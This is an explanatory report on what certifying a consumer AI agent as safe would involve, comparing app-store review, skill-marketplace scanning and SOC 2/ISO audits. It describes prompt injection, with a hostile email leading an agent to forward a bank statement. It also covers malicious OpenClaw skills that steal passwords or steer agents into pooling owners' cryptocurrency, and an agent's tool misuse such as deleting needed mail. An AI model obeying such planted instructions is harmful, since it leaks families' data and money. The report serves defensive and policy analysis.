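# What it would take to certify a consumer AI agent as safe to install

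## What a consumer agent is made of, and what a safety certificate claims

A consumer AI agent is a language model in a loop with software that lets it take actions, such as sending mail or buying goods, towards a goal its user sets. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits for the next question, an agent reads what came back from a web page or a mailbox, picks a next step, carries it out, and repeats this until it finishes the job or gets stuck. By late 2026 ordinary subscribers could use one. Meta announced its agent, Muse, in September, and *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* (Bell, 2026) listed shopping, email and trip planning among its jobs. OpenAI's agents, called dots, launched that same month on the company's Pro plan, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported their arrival on the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. Anthropic's Claude Duet was still a preview with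 a waiting list in October, when CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* described Muse and dots as already popular with consumers.

Hardly anyone who installs a consumer AI agent can usefully inspect it. People can't usefully inspect the kettles and child car seats they buy either, so they rely on a mark showing that someone competent checked the design. A "safe to install" mark would have to provide the same assurance for a product that reads the buyer's mail and spends the buyer's money. The claims a certifier could honestly make depend first on what the product consists of.

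### The parts, and who controls each

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats an agent as a whole software system whose behaviour depends on how its model, control logic, stored state and tools interact. The model's name therefore does not identify the product, since two agents built on the same model can differ in most of what a buyer cares about, including whether they ask the user before paying.

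The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text, including requests to use a tool. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as opening a web page or charging a card. A connector links a tool to one account, such as a family's Gmail inbox. Skills are add-on packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tell the agent how to do a task such as booking a campsite. Memory is whatever the harness keeps from one session to the next. Permissions are the rules for which tools the agent may use and when it has to ask first.

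In OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, the joints are easy to see. freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw* describes a program called the Gateway that handles routing, authentication and sessions, a model that the user picks, and a separate layer with the browser, file access and long-term memory, which turns conversation into action. Control over the parts of an agent splits roughly like this:

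| Part | Vendor | User | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses and replaces it in a hosted agent | Chooses it in OpenClaw | A separate company may supply it |
| Harness | Writes and updates it | Changes its settings | Outside contributors, where the code is open |
| Tools and connectors | Supplies the standard ones | Decides which accounts to connect | Run the mail service, shop or bank at the other end |
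| Skills | May run the marketplace | Installs them, or lets the agent find them | Write and update them |
| Memory | Stores it in a hosted agent | Supplies most of the contents | Can influence it through pages and mail the agent reads |
| Permissions | Sets the defaults and outer limits | Loosens or tightens them | Websites and card networks can refuse an action |

Third-party skills and services make it hard to certify the whole agent, because the agent can add them by itself. MacStories, an Apple news site, reported that OpenClaw, given the right permissions, can install skills and connect itself to new outside services. The project has a marketplace for skills, ClawHub, and *The lobster in the machine*, from the United Nations University, notes that the agent can search for skills automatically. A family may therefore end up with a combination of parts that nobody chose and no laboratory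 has examined.

Where the agent runs also matters. OpenClaw has no hosted version, so the owner supplies the machine, the models, the skills and the data. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run any command on that machine, read and write files, and send messages to anyone its channels reach. In the default single-owner setup, it runs commands without asking for approval, which the project describes as deliberate. An agent inside a web browser, such as Agent Mode in OpenAI's Atlas, works through the browser owner's pages and logged-in sessions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that Agent Mode's tasks tended to stop after a few minutes in tests the year before.

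Dots run on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate computer for each dot, rules that the user can set, and a further check before the dot acts. OpenAI can stop every dot or give them all a new model overnight. The OpenClaw project, by contrast, can only publish code. Each owner combines that code with their own model, settings and skills, so there may be no two identical copies that one certificate could cover.

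### A household agent, and what it cannot take back

Suppose a family installs one agent and gives it access to their email, a browser, a saved payment card and a few third-party add-ons. Companies already offer agents like this. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Google Gemini Can Now Call Businesses and Complete Purchases on Users’ Behalf* (Giret, 2026) reports that Gemini can telephone businesses and check out with Google Pay in the United States. The card payments use Visa and Mastercard tokens, which stand in for the real card number, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026).

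Many of the agent's mistakes would cost the family an afternoon. A wrong calendar entry or a bad draft does little harm, and a bank will often reverse a disputed card payment. Other actions are final, or close to it:

- The agent sends an email, and the recipient reads it.
- It pastes a medical letter or a tax number into a web form that belongs to a stranger.
- It buys a non-refundable ticket, or pays by bank transfer to an account that someone empties the same day.
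- It deletes mail or photographs for good.
- It changes a password or a recovery address and locks the family out of an account.
- It cancels an insurance policy or a school place that the family cannot get back on the same terms.
- It tells someone something on the telephone in the family's name.

Email access is riskier than its place in that list suggests. Most online accounts send password resets to the inbox, so an agent that can read the mail may also be able to get into the user's bank, tax and photo accounts. Approving a single login can also allow later actions on that site. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves a dot's sign-in to a website once, after which the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

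A company that buys an agent is better placed than the family. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that in large organisations, until 18 November 2026, an employee could use a dot only if an administrator had enabled access for their role. Since then, administrators have been able to opt out. A company can also ask a supplier for its audit reports, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and pay someone who knows how to read them. It can give the agent a new work account with little in it. The family has no administrator or security staff, cannot get the audit report, and keeps fifteen years of bank letters, school correspondence and medical results in one inbox. Xcelcor advises users to check which websites the dot may open, which password manager it uses, what it remembers and whether its work trains OpenAI's models. That is sensible advice, but the family cannot learn from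 those settings how often the agent goes wrong.

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, has worked on this gap with Stanford University. Its *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* describes a workshop where one group discussed how to signal an agent's trustworthiness to the public. Another group looked at OAuth and OIDC, the standards by which a person gives a program access to an account. Their designers had predictable software in mind.

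### What a certificate states

In a certificate, a named issuer states that a defined product met defined requirements, identifies the evidence, and specifies the period for which the certificate is valid. A hypothetical certificate for the household agent might read: "Version 4.2, with mail, browser and card connected, a confirmation step before every payment and no add-ons, met requirement set R in tests in January 2027. Valid to 30 June 2027. Laboratory L."

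The object is the thing that has to meet the requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, allows it to be a product, a process, a person or a whole organisation, which can cause confusion. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the American standards institute NIST, separates product certification from management-system certification, which concerns how an organisation runs its policies and procedures. A vendor could hold a management-system certificate and still sell an agent that nobody outside the company has tested. A certificate's scope statement should list the version, tools, settings and uses it covers. Because the invented certificate specifies "no add-ons", it would stop covering our family's agent on the day they installed their first skill.

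ISO/IEC defines a requirement as a stated need or expectation, so nobody checks for needs that were never stated. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard meant to make a coffee pot electrically safe, which fails if it covers the cord but not the heating element. Protections for agents can leave similar gaps. OpenAI says the model does not see the password when a dot signs in through 1Password, but this doesn't limit what the dot does once it is inside the account. A maker's requirements can also differ greatly from a buyer's. Under its security policy, OpenClaw closes a report of prompt injection (planted text that the agent treats as an instruction) without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox (a sealed-off area for running programs). Maintainers who cannot patch the model have reason to sort reports that way, but a family whose agent has just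 forwarded a bank statement to a stranger would still call it a failure. Standards written for agents, such as AIUC-1, are an attempt to state more of what matters.

Evidence comes from several activities that people often don't distinguish in everyday speech. A test determines some characteristic of the object by a set procedure, for example how many of 500 planted emails trick the agent. It produces a result but, as Carnahan and Phelps stress, not a statement that the product conforms. In an audit, someone gathers information and judges it against requirements set beforehand. In a review, as ISO/IEC uses the term, someone then considers whether all this evidence is adequate to support a decision; app stores use the same word for their whole check before they list a product. Attestation is the most ambiguous term. ISO/IEC uses it for any formal statement that an object has met its requirements,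 so a certificate is one type of attestation. In company audits, it means an independent accountant's or auditor's signed opinion on a company's statement about its own controls, and this narrower meaning is more useful for agent vendors.

The period matters because products change. ISO/IEC defines surveillance as the systematic repetition of checks to keep a statement valid, and allows the issuer to suspend or withdraw the statement. A maker that vouches for its own product issues a declaration. Only a body that is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product can issue a certificate. A consumer organisation counts as a "second party", on the user's side, and the vocabulary has no word for a second party's statement. Carnahan and Phelps consider a maker's declaration suitable where the risk is low, or where there are penalties and ways to remove bad products from the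 market. An agent with a saved payment card does not look low-risk. ISO/IEC notes that even a certificate is not a legal guarantee by itself.

### Why "safe" has to mean a stated level of risk

No honest issuer could certify that nothing bad will happen with an agent, though "safe" suggests this in everyday use. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) describes five mismatches between classical software testing and agents. One is that the same agent may take different steps when it gets the same task twice. Another is that goals such as using tools safely are partial and depend on context, so no one can write them down as exact inputs and outputs. The makers don't promise perfect safety either. OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk without removing it, and OpenClaw's advice is to "assume the model can be manipulated"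 and limit the resulting damage.

The remaining claim is that the risk of a named harm is below a stated level in stated uses. The level needs a unit, because a small risk per task can become a large risk per household over a year. Suppose the household agent does 20 tasks a day, or 7,300 a year, and each task has the same independent chance *p* of a serious mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^7300. That is about 52% if *p* is one in 10,000, and about 0.7% if *p* is one in a million. These rates are made up for illustration.

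What the agent is used for matters as much. An agent that only reads mail and writes drafts can leak information if it has some way to send data out, but it cannot empty a bank account. If it also has the user's payment card, the same rate of errors can also lose the user money.

Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible. A performance standard for a water pipe specifies the pressure it must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer, whereas a design standard requires copper of a certain gauge. For an agent, a performance requirement could be "fewer than one unauthorised payment in 100,000 shopping tasks". A design requirement such as "the harness must request approval before each payment" is far easier to check, but it gives little protection to a user who habitually presses "approve". A certificate for agents would probably need both kinds of requirement.

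### Four risks and three kinds of evidence

Add-ons can harm the household. A malicious skill contains instructions or code that serve its author, for example by copying the inbox to an outside server while sorting receipts.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page, email or file without altering the agent itself, and the agent reads the text and treats it as an instruction.

Tool misuse occurs when the agent takes a harmful action with tools it has permission to use. It can happen without an attacker, as when the agent clears out "old" messages and deletes the only copy of a contract.

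Drift is a change in the agent's behaviour after certification, caused by a new model, prompt, tool, skill, memory or remote content. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported a single update that changed memory, skills, automations, plugins and security features, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* brought further changes soon after. A certificate for the version before these updates would describe an agent that many owners no longer ran.

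A certifier can look for these risks in three ways. A static audit inspects code, instructions, settings or documents without running the agent. It can find a skill that contains a command to upload files, but Mirto and colleagues point out that agents often fail because of how the planner, memory and tools work together, which inspecting each part can miss. A behavioural test runs the agent on chosen tasks before release and records what it does. It catches failures of the whole system, but only in situations the tester thought of.

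Runtime monitoring checks the agent's actions during real use and can record, block or stop them. Ge and colleagues retell a case from Anthropic that shows why records of live use are useful. Users of Anthropic's Claude Research system complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The team could not tell whether poor queries, poor choice of sources or broken tools were to blame until it added tracing to the live product. If a household agent keeps such records, somebody may hold a log of the family's mail and purchases.

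Research effort is uneven across these methods and risks. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 dealt mainly with evaluating behaviour and 14 with whether a result stays valid over time. Only one reviewer screened the search results, and the counts do not measure quality. Still, they suggest that someone certifying an agent today would find plenty of published ways to test it before release and much less on how long the result would hold.

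## App-store and marketplace review: inspecting the package

An iPhone owner who installs an app already relies on something close to a "safe to install" mark. Apple and Google inspect apps before listing them, mostly by static audit with some hands-on use, and reject millions of submissions a year. If the household agent were a phone app, it would go through the same review.

### How Apple and Google review an app

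Review begins with the developer, who has to open an account before submitting anything. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company refused more than 138,000 enrolments in 2025. Google banned more than 80,000 developer accounts that year. It also verifies developers' identities, which makes it harder for banned developers to return under another name.

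Software then examines the package. Apple scans it for malware, compares it with other apps and flags suspicious changes in updates. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes. Google's tools warn developers about common faults, such as misused permissions or a broken link to a privacy policy, before submission.

Human reviewers also check apps. As of April 2026, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to give the reviewer a working login, keep the app's servers running during the review and describe each new feature specifically. Apple forbids hidden features and doesn't let apps download code that changes what they do. Google's reviewers use generative AI models to find malicious patterns faster.

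An app that passes review carries a digital signature, which lets the phone detect any later change to the package. The signature shows where the app came from, though a harmful app can carry a valid one. The operating system asks the owner before the app can use things like the camera, contacts or location. Stores also limit what an app may ask for, and Google stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data in 2025. According to 9to5Mac, Apple added a rule in November 2025 that requires an app to disclose when it will share personal data with third-party AI and to get explicit permission first. A household agent that sent the family's mail to another company's model would need that permission.

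Both companies can remove an app later. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 166,899 removals, 90,608 of them for fraud and most of the rest to clear out outdated apps. Google rechecks apps after publication, and its Play Protect software scans Android phones for harmful apps from any source.

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, about 25,000 a day, and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%. That rate doesn't measure the share of apps that are dangerous, partly because developers often submit the same app several times. About 1.35 million rejections cited the "Performance" rules, which cover crashes and unfinished apps as well as hidden features, while only 151,159 cited the "Safety" rules and about 443,000 were over privacy. These counts can overlap because a reviewer can cite several rules in one rejection.

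Google blocked 1.75 million apps in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. Google doesn't publish the total number of submissions, so outsiders can't calculate its rejection rate. Google says the number of blocked apps fell because its defences now deter people from trying, but it would also fall if reviewers missed more bad apps.

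These figures don't show how many harmful apps pass review, which is what a certifier would most like to know. The closest figure is Apple's count of apps that passed review as ordinary games or utilities and later changed to commit fraud. Apple removed nearly 59,000 of these in 2025, from a store of about 2.2 million apps, but the count leaves out any it didn't catch.

### Harm outside the submitted code

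On 16 October 2026 Apple revised its guidelines again. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) describes three changes. One explicitly requires apps to prevent and remove AI-generated intimate images of people who did not consent. Another, rule 2.5.19, restates the ban on apps that behave one way during review and another after approval. The third concerns human trafficking and child exploitation. None sets requirements for what an agent may do in a mailbox or with a saved card.

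Two weeks later, WIRED showed how hard it is to enforce the ban on changed behaviour. In *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, the Mac developer Tsai (2026) quotes WIRED's finding of more than 400 connected apps and web domains, many of them posing as language tutors or workout coaches. Under certain conditions, the apps loaded a web page that made explicit fake images from users' photos. A researcher who analysed the code found that each newly installed app contacted a server that controlled whether the user saw the explicit version. One trigger seems to have been arriving through a particular advertisement, so a reviewer who opened the app normally would probably have seen nothing wrong.

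Apple said the apps complied when it reviewed them and that the developer later replaced the web content they loaded, according to a Taiwanese news report, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026). AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reported that Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation. Tsai concludes that review cannot defend against this tactic and can only police it afterwards.

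App review is based on the assumption that if an app is harmful, the harm lies in the code the developer submitted. That holds for much malware but fits a hosted agent badly. The household agent's phone app might contain little more than a chat window and a sign-in screen, while the model, harness and memory sit on the vendor's servers. Apple's ban on downloaded code helps keep the running app the same as the one Apple reviewed. But the ban doesn't obviously cover a new model on a server or a page of English instructions, and either can change what the agent does as much as new code would. Apple's broader rule for the Mac App Store bars apps from downloading even "resources" that significantly change them from what reviewers saw. An agent that installs its own skills would have trouble complying.

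Store rules are also vaguer than a certificate's requirements could be. Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran App Review at Apple, has written that he kept the guidelines vague on purpose, so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and dishonest developers could not argue around the wording. Tsai quotes him, along with his complaint that a developer had lost an account over a letter that named no app, build or date. A store can decide what to stock under vague rules, but a certifier has to state the requirements that a product met, which gives a dishonest vendor a clearer target.

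### Skills, where the package is mostly text

When an OpenClaw agent judges from a skill's description that the skill would help with a task, it loads the full written instructions into the model's input. *ClawHub Security Signals*, a May 2026 paper by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues from OpenClaw and NVIDIA, examined 67,453 skills from the ClawHub marketplace and found code files in only about a tenth of them. Antivirus software has little to recognise in a skill without code files.

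Add-on marketplaces had problems before language models ran the add-ons. Lentzsch and colleagues studied 90,194 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. According to Koc and colleagues, Lentzsch's team found that vetting was weak, and that developers could publish under any name, did not always fully disclose permissions, and could make changes on their own servers after approval. OpenClaw's skills bring these problems to software that can run commands on its owner's computer.

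Malicious skills appeared on ClawHub within weeks. ClawHavoc, a February 2026 report by the security company Koi, described an audit of 2,857 skills that found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. The count later rose to 824 as the marketplace grew. Some of these skills stole passwords, and others gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) traced 314 malicious skills to a single publisher. None of the many antivirus engines VirusTotal uses flagged one of them, "Yahoo Finance", because the package contained almost no code. Its instructions told the user to download a program from elsewhere and run it as part of the setup. On a Mac, that program stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. VirusTotal caught the skill by having a language model read the instructions and describe what they would lead to.

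ClawHub then began to screen skills before publishing them. A developer uploads a skill or links to its source, and three scanners examine it. An automated reviewer called ClawScan then uses their results, along with information about the skill's origin and publisher, to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawScan also produces a skill card, a short document describing what the skill does and its risks. OpenClaw has proposed a final stage in which ClawHub would sign each approved skill, so that owners could verify that the skill on their machine is the one ClawHub examined. This stage had not been built by the end of May.

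The scanners look at different things, and they differ enormously in how often they raise a flag:

| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and web addresses, using about 70 antivirus and reputation services | 5,225 (7.7%) | Harmful intent or excessive authority in the instructions |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in text and code, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files | 4,434 (6.6%) | Whether the pattern suits the skill's purpose |
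| SkillSpector, from NVIDIA | The meaning of the instructions and the capabilities the skill declares, partly with a language model | 32,856 (48.7%) | Known malware, unseen code and what happens when the skill runs |

### How often the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues measured how far these scanners agree and did not estimate how many skills are malicious. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, slightly more than half of the total, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. The two scanners that agreed most, static analysis and SkillSpector, both flagged 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

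These figures overstate the disagreement because SkillSpector flags so many skills. Even if it had flagged all 4,434 skills that static analysis flagged, the overlap between the two would have been only 13.5%. It flagged 3,511 of them, or 79%, compared with 49% of all skills, which is a fair amount of agreement. Of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged, SkillSpector flagged 26,527.

VirusTotal and static analysis make a better comparison because they flag similar numbers of skills. At least one of them flagged 9,073 skills, and both flagged 586 of those, about 6.5%. A marketplace that used only one would miss most of what the other flags.

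ClawScan labelled 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3%, or 206 skills, malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the malicious group and SkillSpector only 6.8%. But the paper reports that SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 skills and flagged all of the other 14. The 6.8% therefore doesn't support Koc and colleagues' claim that the two scanners detect different kinds of risk, though the claim may well be true.

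This dataset can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because a language model, GPT-5.5, gave nearly all the verdicts and the published labels include no human judgements. The researchers ask others not to treat the verdicts as ground truth. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so it and ClawScan may make the same mistakes, and a harmful skill that both missed could appear in the data as clean.

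People would find some of these skills hard to label as well. SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that uses an existing login to copy meeting notes onto the user's computer, but ClawScan rated it clean because the skill does this openly. Warnings about data leaving the machine were slightly more common among clean skills than among suspicious ones. If the family installs a skill that summarises the inbox and posts the summary to a chat, they want it to send their mail elsewhere. A television remote-control skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer was rated suspicious because it did not properly disclose that it could also receive commands through the messaging app Telegram.

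Some plainly harmful skills got past the checks altogether. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked at ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main screens. It found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked:

- Two posed as assistants for stock traders and installed software that steals data from Macs. They used the same method as more than 300 skills in the ClawHavoc report, yet one had a "Pass" and the other had no verdict.
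- One exploited a limit on what scanners will process. Another security company, JFrog, had exposed it publicly in March, and people could still download it in mid-May.
- One directed agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator could buy first at the lowest price and sell once outsiders had pushed the price up.
- One gave financial advice through links that paid its publisher, who could change the recommendations after installation.

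OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five is few among tens of thousands, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings can't provide a miss rate either. Unit 42 also sells protection against such attacks. The cryptocurrency scheme is the most relevant to a household agent with a saved card, because the skill did its damage through written instructions that the agent followed. NVIDIA's partnership with ClawHub, announced on 1 June, added a scanner that analyzes the meaning of text and might catch more skills of this kind.

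### What inspecting a package can settle

Any certificate for an agent should include package inspection, because it finds some serious faults at almost no cost per package. Once one laboratory has identified a malicious file, every store can block exact copies of it. ClawHub's static analysis found passwords or similar secrets written openly in 1,219 skills. A person would have needed months to read all 67,453 packages. Identity checks make it harder for a banned developer to return, and they are needed because a single publisher can do a lot of harm; one had 314 malicious skills. Software can also compare what an add-on claims to do with the access it requests. A recipe planner that requests access to the family's mail, for example, should be questioned before anyone installs it.

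Even a perfect scan of an approved skill's package could not show what a model will do with the skill, because that depends on things outside the package. Suppose a skill includes the instruction "keep the inbox tidy". One model might move old newsletters to a folder, while another might delete five years of correspondence with a school. The result also depends on whether the harness lets the agent delete mail without asking, what the agent has stored about the family's preferences, and which messages are in the inbox that day.

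Skills that are harmless separately can also cause harm when installed together. A skill that searches all the family's mail for receipts may be acceptable, and so may one that posts a daily summary to a group chat with the neighbours. With both installed, the agent might post a hospital bill to the chat. ClawHub gives each skill its own verdict, which doesn't cover the combination a family runs.

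Koc and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three scanners fully observes what an agent does when it runs a skill, and they cite research showing that safe-looking text does not guarantee safe tool calls. They consider running each skill in a sandbox and recording its tool calls and data flows more accurate, though this would be expensive for a whole marketplace. Even then, the test would cover only one model, one set of permissions and an invented inbox.

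## SOC 2 and management-system audits: inspecting the company

Most of a hosted agent runs on its vendor's servers, which app-store reviewers never see. A business that wants assurance about those servers usually asks the vendor for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls. A control is a rule or mechanism that keeps something from going wrong, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria and the standards that auditors follow.

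### How a SOC 2 engagement works

The vendor first writes a description of its system, including what the service does, what it promises customers, and which servers, staff and suppliers it depends on. It then lists its controls. Zeltser, a security executive, points out that the audited company chooses the auditor, which systems the report covers, and how its controls address each criterion. The vendor of our household agent could include the servers that store the family's mail and leave out its marketplace for skills.

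For a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor judges whether the company's description of its system is fair and its controls are well designed on a single date, so an approval procedure introduced a week earlier can pass. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated over a period, usually by sampling records. *How To Choose A SOC 2 Auditor You Can Trust*, by the accounting firm SC&H, gives three months as the usual minimum for that period and six to twelve months as standard.

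The report contains the system description, management's statement about its controls and the auditor's opinion. A Type 2 report also lists each test and its result. A "clean" opinion means the auditor found no failure serious enough to qualify the opinion. It covers only the controls in scope during the stated period. Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* adds that a clean opinion doesn't guarantee the absence of security problems.

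In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a podcast from the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, AICPA vice-president Amy Pawlicki stresses that SOC 2 "is not a certification". It is an attestation in the accountants' sense, and she says it gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The AICPA also restricts the report to readers who know enough about the system to understand it, which excludes a family deciding whether to install the agent.

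The auditor measures the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, an article for the compliance-software company Secureframe, counts 61 criteria at present and 50 in a draft revision:

| Category | In every report? | What it would concern for the household agent | Criteria now | Criteria in draft |
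|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Yes | Keeping intruders and unauthorised staff out of the vendor's systems | 33 | 20 |
| Availability | Optional | Keeping the service running as promised | 3 | 4 |
| Processing integrity | Optional | Processing requests completely and accurately | 5 | 5 |
| Confidentiality | Optional | Protecting and disposing of confidential information | 2 | 3 |
| Privacy | Optional | Collecting, using, sharing and deleting personal data | 18 | 18 |

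A vendor can therefore get a clean opinion without anyone examining its system for privacy or processing integrity, the two things a family would probably ask about first.

### One control, and the email it doesn't stop

Suppose the vendor has this control: "A second engineer approves every change before release." The criteria currently include one on managing changes. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* explains that, under the AICPA's 2022 guidance, nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. For a Type 2 report covering a year, an auditor might do the following:

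- Obtain a list of all the year's changes from the release system, say 600, and check that the list is complete.
- Pick 25 of them at random.
- Compare the time of each approval with the time of release, and the name of the approver with that of the author.
- Look for the test results that the vendor's procedure requires.
- Inspect the setting that is supposed to block an unapproved release.

Perhaps 24 of the 25 changes are in order, and the other is an emergency fix that was released at night and approved the next morning. The auditor lists that fix as an exception but can still give a clean opinion after deciding that the vendor met the criterion overall. The sample could also miss a larger problem. If 30 of the 600 changes had skipped approval, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 27% of the time.

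Suppose a stranger sends the family an email with hidden instructions to forward their latest bank statement, and the agent obeys. An auditor could still honestly give the vendor a clean opinion, because the vendor's records may show nothing wrong. A second engineer approved this version of the agent, and it passed the vendor's tests, which may not have included a hostile email. The email didn't need the vendor's approval because it didn't change the vendor's software. The access controls also worked, since the agent used a login that the family had given it.

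SOC 2's criteria also cover risk assessment, so a careful auditor might ask why prompt injection is missing from the vendor's list of risks. The vendor might then add a control such as "we test for prompt injection every quarter". But the auditor would mainly check that the tests took place and that someone followed up on the results. SOC 2 sets no maximum attack success rate (the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants).

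The audit covers risks that inspecting or testing the agent would miss. Requiring a second person to approve code changes makes it harder for a dishonest engineer to release code that copies every customer's inbox. Access controls limit which of the vendor's staff can read customers' mail. Change records can also help with drift in the agent's behavior, if the vendor treats a new model or a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions the vendor gives the model) as a change that needs approval.

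### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is specific to AI, but like SOC 2 it applies to the company. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), it requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS hold certificates, though CEPA notes that those of AWS, Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations. A company can show its ISO certificate to anyone, unlike a SOC 2 report.

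For the household agent, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that the vendor assesses the risks of a new model before release, makes a named person responsible, and keeps records of its decisions. The vendor's assessment might list prompt injection, describe some defences and record that a manager accepted the remaining risk. That could well satisfy the standard even if one hostile email in fifty still succeeded. As CEPA says of the current holders, a certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

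Private certification bodies, not ISO, audit the companies and award these certificates. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for those bodies, and national accreditation services can check them. In January 2026 the United Kingdom's service, UKAS, accredited the British Standards Institution to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the first such accreditation under its scheme. A consumer mark would need similar checks on its laboratories, since a family can't judge whether a laboratory is competent.

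CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European standards bodies approved EN 18286, a quality-management standard tied to the EU's AI Act, in June. It covers procedures for risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity throughout an AI system's life. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to it. Once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN-CENELEC expected this recognition later in 2026.

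EN 18286 is aimed at providers of "high-risk" AI systems, and the EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for those systems until 2027 and 2028. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. An agent that sorts mail and buys groceries may fall outside them, and its maker could then ignore EN 18286.

### "Fast and easy" audits

All of this assumes that an auditor did the work. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, warns about companies that sell software for preparing SOC 2 evidence. Dozens now compete, and some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most are not accounting firms and can't sign an opinion, so some have built networks of small firms that sign large numbers of them. Terry O'Brien, a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, said that any five reports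 from such a source are identical apart from the client's logo. The article also warns that a rushed auditor may take the client's word when the work calls for a test.

The software can improve an audit by pulling all 600 changes directly from the release system, which gives the auditor better evidence than screenshots chosen by the vendor. The risk is that the tool's seller will also decide what the auditor concludes. Pawlicki described allegations that some sellers promised clean opinions and drafted boilerplate reports, which accountants signed without doing any of the work. She also said that most service organisations hire credible firms. None of these articles estimates how many reports are bad.

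The best-documented case concerns Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous account by former customers, accused the company of writing auditors' conclusions before any independent review and giving customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The author's company says it negotiated the price of a SOC 2 package down from $15,000 to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 certification (for information security) and a penetration test included. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, DeepDelver alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.

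Delve denied issuing fake reports. It said that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and four days later it offered customers free re-audits, TechInformed reported. Similar wording alone wouldn't prove fraud, because every SOC 2 report addresses the same criteria and much of the language is standard. The claim that conclusions were written in advance is more serious, because it would mean nobody had weighed the evidence. The case also affected an AI supplier, LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to language models. LiteLLM had advertised a Type 2 report. After TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled its earlier certification work, LiteLLM announced it would seek recertification.

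"Trust pages", the public web pages where companies list their security measures, matter especially to consumers because a family that can't get the restricted report has only the trust page or a badge to go by. According to DeepDelver, the author's company could publish a complete trust page before doing any compliance work, and the page listed data-recovery tests that the company says it never ran.

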